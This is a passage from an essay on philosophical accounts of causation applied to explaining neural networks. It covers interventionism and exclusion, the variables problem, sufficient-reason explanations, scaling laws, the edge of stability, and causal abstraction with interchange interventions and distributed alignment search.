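2. The units h1 and h2 cause the answer.
3. Supervenience is not causation, so the causal path from the units to the answer does not go through B1.
4. By the independence condition, an intervention on B1 with respect to the answer must not correlate with changes in h1 and h2.
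5. But B1 cannot change unless h1 or h2 changes.
6. So no intervention on B1 with respect to the answer is possible, and B1 is not a cause of the answer.

The conclusion holds even if the causal model leaves out h1 and h2, because Woodward's definition of an intervention covers all causes of the effect, including those the model omits.

Baumgartner takes the argument to show that anyone who accepts higher-level causes must give up one of its premises, not that such causes are impossible. One could reject step 1 and say that B1 is identical to the state of h1 and h2. Many philosophers want to keep the two distinct because the same task-level state consists of different units in other networks, though identifying them is appealing for a single network.

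Blanchard (2023), in *The causal efficacy of composites*, shows that the problem extends well beyond psychology. Whether a gun fires supervenes on the states of its particles, and these particles influence the victim's body. By the same reasoning, no one could intervene on the firing with respect to the victim's death, so the firing would not cause it. The units of a network would face the same problem as B1, since the stored value of h1 supervenes on the electrical state of a chip.

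### Woodward's reply and what it costs

In *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion* (2011), Woodward replies that the argument rests on a mistake about what to hold fixed. When we test whether a barometer causes storms, we hold the atmospheric pressure fixed because it could affect the storm whatever the barometer reads. But holding h1 and h2 fixed while changing B1 describes a situation that could not occur. Woodward therefore revised the definitions to exempt a variable's supervenience base from the route and independence conditions. In *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems* (Woodward 2022), an intervention on a higher-level variable also changes what realises it. Changing (1,0) to (0,0) then counts as an intervention on B1, and B1 is a cause of the answer.

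Baumgartner objects that such interventions cannot show that a higher-level variable is a cause. If B1 changes and the answer changes with it, the units and B1 may both have caused the change in the answer, or the units alone may have caused it. Every possible experiment of the revised kind has the same result in either case. Interventionists hold that there is no causal difference without a difference in what manipulations would achieve, so they have no grounds for saying that B1 contributes.

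This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks B1 has an influence beyond that of the units. It is less serious if "B1 causes the answer" means only that the answer changes with B1, no matter how someone changes B1. That claim is testable, because it would have been false if (1,0) and (0,1) had led to different answers. The reply therefore keeps higher-level causes but gives up the idea that they have an additional influence.

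Blanchard also objects that the revised definitions admit too many causes. In one example, a court finds a defendant guilty only if all three judges vote to convict, and the first judge becomes nervous after voting to convict. The verdict supervenes on the three votes. Some ways of changing the verdict change the first judge's vote, and so change whether this judge is nervous. The verdict therefore counts as a cause of the nervousness, even if the judge never learns the verdict. Similarly, if someone attached a light to the network that came on whenever h1 was active, B1 would count as a cause of the light coming on, even though the light responds only to h1.

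Woodward describes a stricter definition that would exclude these cases. It requires two values of X such that every intervention that changes X from one to the other changes Y in the same way. B1 would then not be a cause of the light, because producing a mismatch through h2 leaves the light off. B1 would still be a cause of the answer, at least for ordinary activations. However, the stricter definition makes many everyday causal claims false. Suppose the alternative to a scarlet target is any target that is not scarlet. Some interventions would then replace scarlet with another shade of red and the pigeon would still peck, so the target's being scarlet would not be a cause of the pecking. Woodward regards neither definition as more correct and generally uses the weaker one.

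Requiring proportionality would also solve the case of the judges, but Blanchard rejects the requirement because it arguably implies that firing a gun at close range does not cause the victim's death, since such shots are not always fatal. McDonnell (2016) likewise argues that proportionality cannot protect higher-level causes from exclusion.

Thomas Polger and colleagues propose instead to define interventions relative to a model and to keep B1 and its units out of the same model. Blanchard argues that this leads either back to exclusion or to too many causes, depending on which variables a model may omit. The dispute has since moved to the theory of Bayesian networks, which represent causal structure by patterns of probability. Gebharter and Sekatskaya (2024), in *Mental causation, interventionism, and probabilistic supervenience*, develop what they consider the strongest interventionist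 exclusion argument and propose a way around it. Stern and Eva, in *Anti-reductionist Interventionism*, reject an earlier argument by Gebharter because it relies on assumptions they find unmotivated.

### The variables problem

Even if higher-level variables can be causes, interventionists may not be able to say which of them to use. In *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, Franklin-Hall (2014) points out that almost anything with at least two values can be a variable. Scientists prefer explanations at a moderately high level, but Franklin-Hall argues that none of the standards interventionists have proposed selects those explanations.

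The objection was originally aimed at Woodward's 2010 version of proportionality, which requires each change in the cause to go with a change in the effect. A variable whose only values are "scarlet" and "cyan" matches the pigeon's pecking perfectly, because the pigeon pecks at scarlet and not at cyan. This variable is just as proportional as "red or not red", so the standard gives no reason to prefer the higher-level one.

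One could add exhaustivity, the requirement that the values of the cause cover all the ways in which the effect or its absence might come about. This favours red over the scarlet–cyan variable, because the red variable also covers all the other colours. But exhaustivity also favours causes that list many alternatives and so give little information about what happened. If the pigeon would also peck when someone gave it food, tickled its chin or stimulated its cerebellum, then a variable with the value "red target, food, tickling or stimulation" is more exhaustive than red. Similarly, ecologists explain a fall in the number of rabbits by a rise in the number of foxes, but exhaustivity would favour "more foxes, a flood, hunters, rabbit influenza or an earthquake".

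Stability seems to count against the longer list of causes. A causal relationship is stable if it would still hold under changes in background conditions. Pecking at red targets requires light and a working nerve from the eye. The longer list requires the background conditions for every route to pecking, so it is less stable. But Franklin-Hall shows that one can include these conditions in the variable itself. One value would then cover every complete circumstance in which the pigeon pecks, and the other every complete circumstance in which it does not. This variable meets all three standards perfectly but explains almost nothing.

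The same sequence is possible in the network. Each variable in the table matches the answer exactly, as long as the second pair is alike in the first two rows and the network is working normally in the first three.

| One value | Other value | What the variable leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| h1 and h2 are (1,0) | h1 and h2 are (0,0) | the state (0,1) and the second pair |
| The first pair is mismatched | The first pair is alike | the second pair |
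| Exactly one pair is mismatched | Both pairs or neither are mismatched | faults and unusual activations |
| The network is in any state that leads to "different relation" | It is in any other state | nothing |

The last row explains the answer in the way that Molière's doctor explains why opium makes people sleepy, by its power to cause sleep.

Woodward replies that Franklin-Hall's long list combines several variables that one should keep apart. An experimenter can change the colour of the target and tickle the pigeon independently of each other. The routes to pecking can also fail independently, since a blindfold stops the pigeon from responding to red but not to tickling. Only a model with separate variables can represent this independence, so it shows more of what the pecking depends on.

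This suggests a reason to stop at B1 and B2 instead of continuing to "exactly one pair is mismatched". If someone cut the connections from h1 and h2 to the second layer, the answer would depend on B2 alone, which the combined variable could not represent. A regularity theorist had no such reason. But the same argument applies one level down, because h1 and h2 can also be set independently, and disabling only h1 changes four answers in a way that B1 cannot represent. The units are therefore the best variables if every separate breakdown matters, while nothing rules out the combined variable if no breakdown does. B1 and B2 are the right choice only for someone who wants to know what happens when the processing of a whole pair fails. Woodward accepts that explanations depend on interests in this way, since someone has to choose what to explain.

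Franklin-Hall considers two other restrictions. One would allow only natural variables, as Lewis did for laws, but this conflicts with Woodward's wish to avoid metaphysical commitments. The other would appeal to human purposes. John Campbell, for example, prefers variables that people can manipulate, which favours psychological explanations because talking to someone is easier than altering their neurons. In artificial networks, this standard tends to favour explanations in terms of units, since researchers can set the units directly and can change B1 only by changing them.

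The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Michael Strevens's proposal that one may weaken the description of a cause only as long as the processes it covers remain close to one another in terms of fundamental physics. A thrown rock and a sonic boom can both shatter a window, but they are too different to count as a single cause. By this standard, (1,0) and (0,1) probably count as one, while the states of two networks with different designs may not.

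### Ambiguous manipulation

Some higher-level variables are poor causes because the result of changing them depends on how one does it. Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines called such manipulations ambiguous in 2004. The standard example is total cholesterol, whose two main components are low-density lipoprotein (LDL), which raises the risk of heart disease, and high-density lipoprotein (HDL), which lowers it.

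*Well Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* describes a hypothetical trial in which one group keeps a high level of total cholesterol through diet and another keeps a medium level. The medium group is 20 per cent less likely to develop heart disease. This result reflects the mixture of LDL and HDL that the diets produced, since the same total can consist of different amounts of each. Ignoring minor components, a total of 200 could be 120 of LDL and 80 of HDL, or 160 of LDL and 40 of HDL. Another diet with the same totals might have had no benefit, or even done harm, so the trial does not establish that lowering total cholesterol prevents heart disease.

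Randomisation cannot remove this problem, because it lies in the variable itself and not in how people were assigned to groups. In Woodward's terms, the components are not irrelevant to heart disease conditional on the total. Total cholesterol is still a cause under the weaker definition of causation, which requires only that some ways of changing the total would change the risk.

The network also has ambiguous variables, such as whether at least one pair is mismatched. Of the twelve inputs out of sixteen with at least one mismatched pair, eight have the answer "different relation" and four have the answer "same relation". Making at least one pair mismatched therefore has no single result. B1 is not ambiguous in this way, because both ordinary ways of producing a mismatch in the first pair have the same result as long as the second pair is unchanged.

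Lower-level descriptions can be ambiguous as well. Rescorla's example is a bridge that collapses whenever the weight on it exceeds 5,000 kg, and that one day collapses under 8,356 kg. If the variable's values are "exactly 8,356 kg" and "any other weight", there is no definite answer to whether the bridge would have stood under a different weight, since 8,000 kg would also have destroyed it and 4,000 kg would not. The variable "more than 5,000 kg or not" gives a definite answer, and so does a variable with a value for every possible weight. Rescorla sees no explanatory gain in using the more detailed of these two. A variable at any level is thus ambiguous when one of its values leaves open whether the effect occurs.

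### Parts and wholes

Interventions can also help identify the parts of a mechanism. On Craver's interventionist account of constitution, called mutual manipulability, a part is relevant to the behaviour of the whole if intervening on the part would change the behaviour of the whole, and intervening on the behaviour of the whole would change the part. For example, blocking the sodium channels in a nerve cell's membrane stops the electrical pulse, and triggering a pulse opens the channels. The channels are therefore part of the mechanism for the pulse.

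Whether a part belongs to a mechanism can depend on which interventions one allows. Ablating g3 on (1,0,0,0) does not change the answer, which suggests that g3 is not part of the mechanism behind it. But raising g3 to 2 makes the output's sum 1 − 0.99 × 2 = −0.98, so y is 0 and the answer becomes "same relation". g3 therefore belongs to the mechanism if it is enough that some possible intervention on it changes the answer.

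Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter raised a more basic objection in 2016, which Blanchard summarises. The part is not a causal effect of the whole, so any process that changes both must count, on Woodward's original definitions, as a direct cause of each. The process therefore affects the part by a path that does not go through the whole, which violates the route condition. Philosophers call such a manipulation fat-handed, because it affects more than its target. So no one can intervene on a whole with respect to one of its parts, and half of Craver's test cannot be carried out as stated.

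Woodward's exemption for supervenience bases does not help. If an intervention on the whole may change its parts directly, the parts do change under such interventions, and the revised definition makes the whole a cause of its own parts, which is what Craver wanted to avoid. *Why there isn't inter-level causation in mechanisms* (2015) proposes accepting that these experiments are fat-handed and using this to explain how levels are related without causation between them. On that reading, experiments on wholes are still useful. When a researcher gives the network a mismatched first pair and finds that h1 becomes active, the input has changed the unit and the mismatch together, and the result is evidence that one helps to make up the other.

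## Explaining neural networks by rules and empirical laws

Researchers often explain neural networks by rules or laws, the kinds of explanation that best suit the regularity account. A rule relates features of an input to the network's output, while a law of training relates quantities that describe the whole network, such as its size and average error.

### Sufficient reasons

*A Unified Logical Framework for Explanations in Classifier Systems* (Liu and Lorini, 2021) gives the example of Alice, who applies for a loan. A program accepts applicants if and only if they are employed and either male or property owners. Alice is employed and lives in the city centre, but she is not male and owns no property, so the program rejects her. Being neither male nor a property owner is enough for rejection, so as long as both facts hold, changing her employment status or address would make no difference.

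Together, these two facts are a sufficient reason for the decision. Suppose a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes, gives the output y for the input x. According to the definition in *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026), a set H of features is a sufficient reason if and only if it meets two conditions:

- Sufficiency: every possible input with the same values as x on the features in H also has the output y.
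- Minimality: no smaller set of features taken from H is sufficient.

Without the second condition, the whole input would always qualify as a sufficient reason. Researchers also call a sufficient reason an abductive explanation or a prime-implicant explanation. According to *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (2022), Shih, Choi and Darwiche introduced the idea in 2018 under the name "prime-implicant explanation".

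A decision can have more than one sufficient reason. If an applicant is unemployed, not male and without property, unemployment is sufficient for the rejection, and so is the combination of not being male and having no property. Every fact in each reason is needed to make it sufficient, but unemployment is the smallest reason because it is a single fact. Finding the smallest reason is intractable for neural networks in general, according to *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026). Most methods therefore start with all the features and remove them one by one, as long as a verifier can still prove that the rest are sufficient. These proofs may cover only inputs within a chosen distance of the original.

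### Sufficient reasons and Mackie's clauses

The loan program rejects applicants if and only if they are unemployed, or are neither male nor property owners. This rule has the same form as Mackie's pattern for the house fire. A sufficient reason is a clause that holds in the actual case. Alice's not being male is an INUS condition of her rejection. For the unemployed applicant, both clauses hold and the rejection is overdetermined, so a researcher can report both reasons.

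The definition removes superfluous features from each clause but not superfluous clauses from the list, whereas Graßhoff and May required both. The difference can matter in the Manchester hooters example. Suppose a program predicts whether the London workers leave, given whether it is five o'clock, whether the hooters sound, whether engineers are testing them and whether there is a fire drill. "The hooters sound and no one is testing them" is a sufficient reason for the workers' leaving if the possible inputs include only combinations that actually occur. It is not sufficient if every combination is possible, because the hooters could then sound at noon without a test. Liu and Lorini's framework allows either set of possible inputs.

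Allowing every combination is like letting someone set each input independently, which is an interventionist idea. Liu and Lorini argue that such explanations rest on Woodward's notion of invariance, applied to a single decision instead of a generalisation. Alice's sufficient reason identifies what one must hold fixed for the decision to stay the same under any other change. They contrast this with a change that would reverse the decision, such as changing only her gender. Similarly, *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) proves that one definition of a causal explanation for image classifiers is equivalent to that of an abductive explanation.

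The two accounts agree so closely because a classifier, in this framework, has only inputs and an output. Liu and Lorini point out that many disputes about causation, including how it differs from correlation, arise only when there are intermediate variables.

### What the rules leave out

The example network answers "different relation" if and only if an odd number of its four inputs are 1, so changing any one input changes the answer. A sufficient reason for any answer, such as the one on (1,0,0,0), must therefore include all four inputs. The full set of rules for "different relation" has eight clauses with four conditions each, one for each combination of inputs that gives that answer.

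The list of sufficient conditions grows quickly with the number of inputs. *CNF Encodings of Parity* (2022) proves that a formula in conjunctive normal form needs at least 2ⁿ⁻¹ clauses to express whether an odd number of n inputs are 1. The proof uses the same fact, that changing any single input changes the answer, and it also applies to lists of sufficient conditions. With 20 inputs, the list would need at least 524,288 conditions.

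The eight clauses are true of any network that computes the same function, including the alternative network with one unit for each of the eight inputs. Each clause matches a unit in that network, but no unit matches a clause in the original, where h1 is active on four inputs. We therefore cannot tell from the rules whether a network compares two differences or stores eight separate cases. To explain how a network gets from input to answer, we need variables inside it.

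Some researchers now prove sufficiency for internal parts too. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presents algorithms that find minimal circuits in vision models and prove that a circuit agrees with the full model across a continuous range of inputs. The algorithms can also prove agreement across a range of replacement values for the components outside the circuit.

Such proofs can expose differences that testing a finite set of inputs misses. With g3 and g4 set to 0, the rest of the example network answers all sixteen ordinary inputs correctly. But suppose the input (1,0,1,0) becomes (1,0,0.9,0), so that a = 1 and b = 0.9. The full network still answers "same relation", because 0.1 − 0.99 × 1.9 is negative. The circuit without g3 and g4 has y = 0.1 and answers "different relation", as it does after any other change that makes a and b unequal, however small. So one role of g3 and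 g4 is to keep the answer stable when the inputs differ slightly from the ordinary ones.

### Regions of inputs

A sufficient reason often covers only a few of the inputs that lead to an output. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity*, instead look for conditions that are both sufficient and necessary. They search for a region A of inputs and a region B of outputs such that the output is in B if and only if the input is in A.

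Their measure extends Pearl's probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS), the probability that setting a cause to 1 would produce the effect and setting it to 0 would prevent it. For regions, one draws an input at random from inside A and another from outside A. PNS is the probability that the first output is in B and the second is not. Because the draws are independent, it is the product of two probabilities:

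PNS(A, B) = P(output in B, for inputs in A) × P(output not in B, for inputs outside A)

The table applies this to the example network, where B is the answer "different relation" and all sixteen inputs are equally likely.

| Region A | Inputs in A with "different relation" | Inputs outside A with "same relation" | PNS |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first pair is mismatched | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 0.25 |
| The input is (1,0,0,0) | 1 of 1 | 8 of 15 | 0.53 |
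| The first pair is mismatched and the second is alike | 4 of 4 | 8 of 12 | 0.67 |
| Exactly one pair is mismatched | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 1 |

The measure favours "exactly one pair is mismatched", so, like the regularity account, it offers no reason to keep B1 and B2 separate. Defining A as the set of all inputs whose outputs are in B also gives a perfect score for any network. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this, but note that for neural networks this set is usually too irregular to interpret, so they restrict A to regions with a simple algebraic description. As with Franklin-Hall's all-inclusive variables, ruling out a trivial explanation requires a further condition, in this case that people can understand the result.

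Chen and colleagues call the relation between A and B a causal regularity, but they define it by interventions on the input. The two descriptions are compatible for inputs because nothing else in the model causes them, so observing an input and setting it to the same value lead to the same output.

### Scaling laws

Sufficient reasons concern the outputs of one network, while laws of training describe how performance differs across many. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained language models to predict the next token, a word or part of a word. They measured each model's test loss L, the average of −ln p over new text, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss is better. They found three power laws:

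- L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076, where N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the model (excluding those that encode tokens and their positions)
- L = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095, where D is the number of tokens in the training data
- L = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050, where C is the amount of computation in petaflop/s-days, each about 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations

Each law applies when the other two quantities do not limit the model's performance. Doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95. Halving the loss by increasing computation alone takes 2²⁰ (about a million) times as much computation. The laws held over six orders of magnitude in N, more than two in D and eight in C. They cannot hold indefinitely, because the loss must level off before it reaches zero. The large constants in the laws depend on how the text is divided into tokens and have no deeper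 meaning.

A model's shape had very little effect on its loss. The loss of a model with 6 wide layers was within 3 per cent of the loss of a model with 48 narrower layers. In Woodward's terms, shape is almost irrelevant to the loss, conditional on the number of parameters. Models with fewer than two layers and models with extreme proportions were exceptions.

### The edge of stability

Another law concerns training. Each step of gradient descent moves the parameters in the direction that reduces the loss fastest, by a distance equal to the slope times a step size η. The loss also has a curvature in each direction. Researchers call the largest curvature the sharpness, which is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives.

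A simple case shows why sharpness matters. Suppose the loss is ½ax², where x is the only parameter and a is the curvature. The slope is ax, so each step of gradient descent with learning rate η replaces x with (1 − ηa)x. If a is greater than 2/η, this factor is below −1, and x overshoots the minimum by more at every step. With η = 0.01, the threshold is 200. A curvature of 150 gives a factor of −0.5, so x approaches the minimum, while a curvature of 250 gives −1.5, so x moves away from it.

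Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, found that even in successful training, the sharpness tends to rise until it reaches the threshold of 2/η and then stays at or just above it. The loss goes up and down from step to step but keeps falling over longer periods. In one experiment, they trained a network with η = 2/200 until its sharpness levelled off near 200, then reduced η to 2/300. The sharpness immediately began to rise again and stopped at the new threshold of 300.

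This law has exceptions too. Cohen and colleagues used all the training data at every step. Most training uses small random batches instead, and the sharpness then does not settle at a fixed value. They also found less sharpening in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) adds that the sharpness rises only if it starts below its eventual stable value and the step size allows the rise.

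Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, redefined the edge of stability to apply to random batches and to the more complex training methods that language models use. They found that it was common in models with up to 787 million parameters but disappeared when the step size or the batch size was small enough. A strict regularity theorist would have to write these exceptions into the law, whereas an interventionist would take them to mark the range over which the generalisation is invariant.

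### A mechanics of learning

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) uses these laws as part of its case for a theory it calls learning mechanics. It argues that the training process is as open to study as the finished network, since researchers know the network's design, its data, its goal and the rule for changing its parameters. The obstacle is complexity, which physicists often overcome by describing averages instead of individual particles. Simon, Kunin and colleagues also draw encouragement from simplified networks that have exact mathematical solutions and from patterns that recur across very different networks. They note that many physical laws, such as Kepler's and Boyle's, began as observed regularities that later theories explained.

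Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology. Interpretability researchers can identify what a component represents, but their findings are mostly qualitative. Learning mechanics would be quantitative, but too low-level to deal with meaning by itself. It could test assumptions that interpretability researchers rely on, such as that a circuit occupies only a small part of a network. It might also explain why training produces particular circuits, such as those with induction heads. Interpretability research, in turn, gives theorists specific phenomena to explain.

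Scaling laws for test loss cannot explain how a model reached a particular answer, because two models can have the same loss and use different circuits.

Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, is more cautious about regularities in deep learning. They support predictions, but usually only in settings close to those in which researchers found them. By contrast, the same law of gravity applies to objects on the Earth's surface and to the Moon's orbit. This criticism applies well to the exact exponents of the scaling laws, which come from particular models and texts. It applies less to the threshold 2/η, which follows mathematically for any quadratic loss with positive curvature.

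### Whether the laws explain

By Hempel and Oppenheim's standards, one can explain a model's loss by deducing it from a scaling law. For example, the third law implies a loss of about 2.66 for one petaflop/s-day of computation. But one can also deduce the computation from the loss, since C = 3.1 × 10⁸ / L²⁰, and the loss does not explain the computation, just as the length of a flagpole's shadow does not explain the flagpole's height.

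A regularity theorist can reply that training comes before the final loss. This gets the direction of causation right, but it does not exclude false causes. Suppose everyone trains models on the same type of chip, so the electricity they use is proportional to the computation. The loss then also follows a power law in electricity, and the electricity is used before the final loss is reached. Yet if someone repeated a training run on less efficient chips, they would use more electricity and the loss would stay the same. As with the Manchester hooters, a regularity theorist can exclude the false cause only if such a run takes place, but an interventionist can exclude it without one.

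The edge of stability raises the same issue. Someone who finds that the sharpness has settled at 300 can infer that the step size η is about 2/300. But Cohen and colleagues changed the sharpness by changing the step size, whereas changing the sharpness would not change the step size written in the program.

Simon and colleagues treat the scaling law itself as something to explain. They write "We still do not know" why the loss follows a power law or what determines the exponent, and they list predicting exponents as an open problem. Researchers also lack a general explanation of why sharpness rises. They have a better idea of why it stops rising, which is that the growing oscillations push the parameters towards flatter regions. A law can still explain particular cases when it is itself unexplained, as Galileo's law helped to explain how bodies fall before anyone could derive it from Newton's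 laws.

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, have such a derivation for models that only the amount of data holds back. They start from two regularities in text:

- As a reader takes more preceding tokens into account, the uncertainty about the next token falls towards a minimum. With n tokens, the remaining excess is proportional to n^−γ.
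- The correlation between tokens that are n positions apart is proportional to n^−β.

In a training set of P tokens, random variation in the measured correlations is proportional to P^(−1/2). A model can learn from a correlation only if the correlation is larger than this noise. The distance over which a model can use context is therefore proportional to P^(1/(2β)). Substituting this distance into the first regularity makes the excess loss proportional to P^(−γ/(2β)), so the exponent of the scaling law is γ/(2β).

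The prediction closely matched experiments on two text datasets, with no parameters fitted to the loss curves. It assumes that models quickly learn whatever is within their reach, which Cagnetta and colleagues expect to be false for shallow networks. Hempel could accept this as a covering-law explanation of a law. Woodward could accept it too, because we can use it to answer a what-if question: if correlations faded with an exponent β twice as large and γ stayed the same, the scaling law's exponent would be half as large.

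### How far the accounts compete

An interventionist can treat the scaling laws as invariant generalisations without showing that they are laws of nature. Kaplan and colleagues varied the size of their models from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters and the training data from 22 million to 23 billion tokens, so their results show how changing these settings affects the loss.

Computation, like total cholesterol, is an ambiguous variable. It is roughly 6NBS, where B is the number of tokens in each batch and S is the number of training steps, so one can increase it only by increasing N, B or S, and the effect on the loss depends on which. The third law avoids the ambiguity by assuming the best possible allocation among the three. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that the best use of ten times the computation is a model about 5.4 times as large, batches 1.7 times as large and about 7 per cent more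 training steps. Hoffmann and colleagues revised this allocation in 2022.

An interventionist therefore has a reason to prefer the number of parameters and the training settings as causes, and to read the third law as describing a policy for allocating computation. A regularity theorist has no such reason, because the third law is as regular as the other two.

For inputs and training settings, interventionist and regularity accounts rarely disagree about which generalisations explain. Researchers can set these variables directly and have done so many times, so the regularities they record are results of interventions. The accounts still disagree about whether a law explains because one can deduce its instances from it or because it shows what would happen under a change. The choice of account matters more for variables that always change together in ordinary runs, such as g1 and g3 when the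 second pair is alike.

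## Explaining neural networks by task-level algorithms

Many researchers use an algorithm written in task-level concepts to explain how a network gets from its input to its answer. For example, the algorithm might check whether each of two pairs matches and then compare the two results. Several algorithms can give the same answers, so researchers need a way to tell which one describes what happens inside the network.

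The theory of causal abstraction defines when a coarse causal model correctly describes a more detailed one. Researchers have applied it to weather patterns and brains as well as to neural networks. It makes the interventionist account precise by requiring a task-level algorithm to match the network when someone changes the network's internal variables, as well as on ordinary runs.

### Matching interventions

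The most general relation of this kind is exact transformation, which Paul Rubenstein and colleagues introduced in 2017. It requires two translations. The function τ turns states of the network into states of the algorithm, and ω turns interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. Let L be the network, H the algorithm, and Run(L, i) the values of all the network's variables after an intervention i. H is an exact transformation of L if and only if, for every intervention i that ω covers:

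τ(Run(L, i)) = Run(H, ω(i))

Intervening on the network, running it and translating the result must give the same values as translating the intervention and running the algorithm. Every state of the algorithm must also be the translation of some state of the network.

A constructive abstraction also assigns each variable of the algorithm its own group of network variables, and the groups do not overlap. An alignment map assigns values of the group to values of the algorithm's variable. For the example network, Geiger, Harding and Icard align B1 with h1 and h2, B2 with h3 and h4, C with y, and each input with itself. Nothing in the algorithm corresponds to g1 through g4.

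*Causal Abstraction* proves that any such alignment combines three steps: dropping some variables (g1 to g4), merging others into groups (h1 with h2), and merging values that the algorithm does not distinguish, such as (1,0) and (0,1). Proportionality matters in the last step.

An interchange intervention tests the equation. As before, copying h1 and h2 from the source (1,0,0,0) to the base (1,1,0,0) makes y equal to 0.01, which translates to C = 0, or "different relation". If we instead translate the intervention first, the copied state (1,0) means B1 = 0, while B2 is still 1, so running the algorithm also gives C = 0.

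This also works for every other choice of base and source, because whatever values one copies, a and b are each 0 or 1, and the network outputs "same relation" exactly when they are equal. The algorithm is therefore a constructive abstraction of the network.

The result depends on limiting the alignment map to values that real inputs produce. If the map covered all numbers, setting h1 to 200 on (1,0,1,0) would break the match, because B1 would still be 0 but the answer would change. The limit also explains why the two ablations of h1 on (1,0,0,0) had different results. Setting h1 to 0 puts h1 and h2 in the state (0,0), which sets B1 to 1. Setting h1 to its average of 0.25 produces a state outside the map, so this ablation neither supports nor contradicts the algorithm.

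Exact transformation also excludes ambiguous variables such as total cholesterol. A model that contains only the total gives a single risk of heart disease for each level, so it would fail the equation for at least one mixture of LDL and HDL. Causal abstraction therefore agrees with Woodward's stricter definition of a cause, which requires every way of making the same change to have the same effect. But an intervention on B1 is just an intervention on h1 and h2, so the theory does not answer Baumgartner's objection that the units alone may cause the change in the answer.

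### Interchange intervention accuracy

Trained networks rarely match an algorithm exactly, so researchers usually report a score for how closely they match. One such score, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), is the proportion of interchange interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. If the base and source are always the same input, IIA equals ordinary accuracy.

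The example network has 16 × 16 = 256 pairs of base and source. The table shows the IIA for three ways of aligning B1 with units.

| Units aligned with B1 | Pairs with matching outputs | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| h1 and h2 | 256 | 100% |
| h1 alone | 176 | 69% |
| g3 alone | 160 | 63% |

A score of 69 per cent is poor, since copying a component with no effect on the output would score 50 per cent. Copying h1 alone fails because h1 is 0 both when the first pair is alike and when it is (0,1). It can also leave h1 and h2 at (1,1), which no input produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) deals with such side effects in larger networks. The low score for g3 shows how IIA differs from a test of regularities. On ordinary inputs, g3 is active exactly when the first pair is mismatched, but copying it rarely changes B1.

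IIA is one measure of approximate abstraction. To define such a measure, one chooses a way to score how similar two results are, a probability for each intervention, and a statistic that summarises the similarities. For IIA, two results count as similar only if the outputs agree, and the statistic is the average.

The choice between average and maximum error can matter. Suppose a coarse model of addition rounds every number down to a multiple of ten. The sum of 17 and 25 is 42, which rounds down to 40, but the coarse model adds 10 and 20 and gets 30. This error of 10 occurs whenever the last digits add up to ten or more, as they do in 45 of the 100 possible combinations. The average error is therefore 4.5, while the maximum is 10. An average can hide a type of input on which an algorithm always fails, but a maximum can be the same whether the algorithm fails once or a thousand times. *Multi-Level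 Causal Embeddings* (Schooltink and Zennaro, 2026) uses the maximum.

### Variables spread across units

Early work on causal abstraction assumed that each variable of an algorithm has its own units in the network. Researchers had to try one group of units after another, and they would find nothing if the network spread each variable over many units. Connectionists such as Paul Smolensky had argued in the 1980s that networks do this.

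*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a network that decides whether two inputs p and q, each 0 or 1, are both 1. The network has two units, u1 = 0.94p − 0.34q and u2 = 0.34p + 0.94q, and answers "yes" if their sum is more than 1.8. It answers correctly for all four inputs. If the base input is (0,1) and the source input is (1,1), copying u1 from the source run into the base run gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network answers "no". An algorithm that stores p and q separately would answer "yes", because changing p to 1 makes both inputs 1. So u1 does not correspond to p, and neither does u2.

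The weights 0.94 and 0.34 are the cosine and sine of 20 degrees. The units hold p and q in a coordinate system that is turned by 20 degrees, and one can turn it back:

- r1 = 0.94u1 + 0.34u2 = p
- r2 = −0.34u1 + 0.94u2 = q

Copying r1 from the source makes both r1 and r2 equal to 1. Unit u1 is then 0.60 and unit u2 is 1.28. Their sum is 1.88, and the answer is "yes", as in the algorithm.

Geiger, Harding and Icard call such a redescription a translation. It is a one-to-one function from the states of one set of variables to the states of another, so it loses no information. An algorithm is an abstraction under translation of a network if and only if it is a constructive abstraction of some translation of that network, where the translation belongs to a specified class, such as rotations. That is, one first describes the network with new variables and then groups them into the algorithm's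 variables. This makes the interventions less direct, because changing r1 changes both units, each of which still partly depends on the base input.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a suitable rotation from data:

1. Run the network on a base and a source input, and record the activations of one layer.
2. Rotate both sets of activations with a matrix R.
3. Replace k of the base's rotated values with the source's.
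4. Rotate the result back and finish running the network.
5. Compare the output with the algorithm's output after the same interchange, and adjust R by gradient descent to reduce the difference.

The network and the algorithm stay fixed throughout, and only R changes. If R contains just the k directions to replace, one per row, steps 2 to 4 amount to:

v_new = v_base + Rᵀ(R v_source − R v_base)

The formula replaces the base's component along those directions with the source's. Researchers originally had to choose k by hand. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), which applied the method to the language model Alpaca, introduced a version that learns k as well.

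### The hierarchical equality experiment

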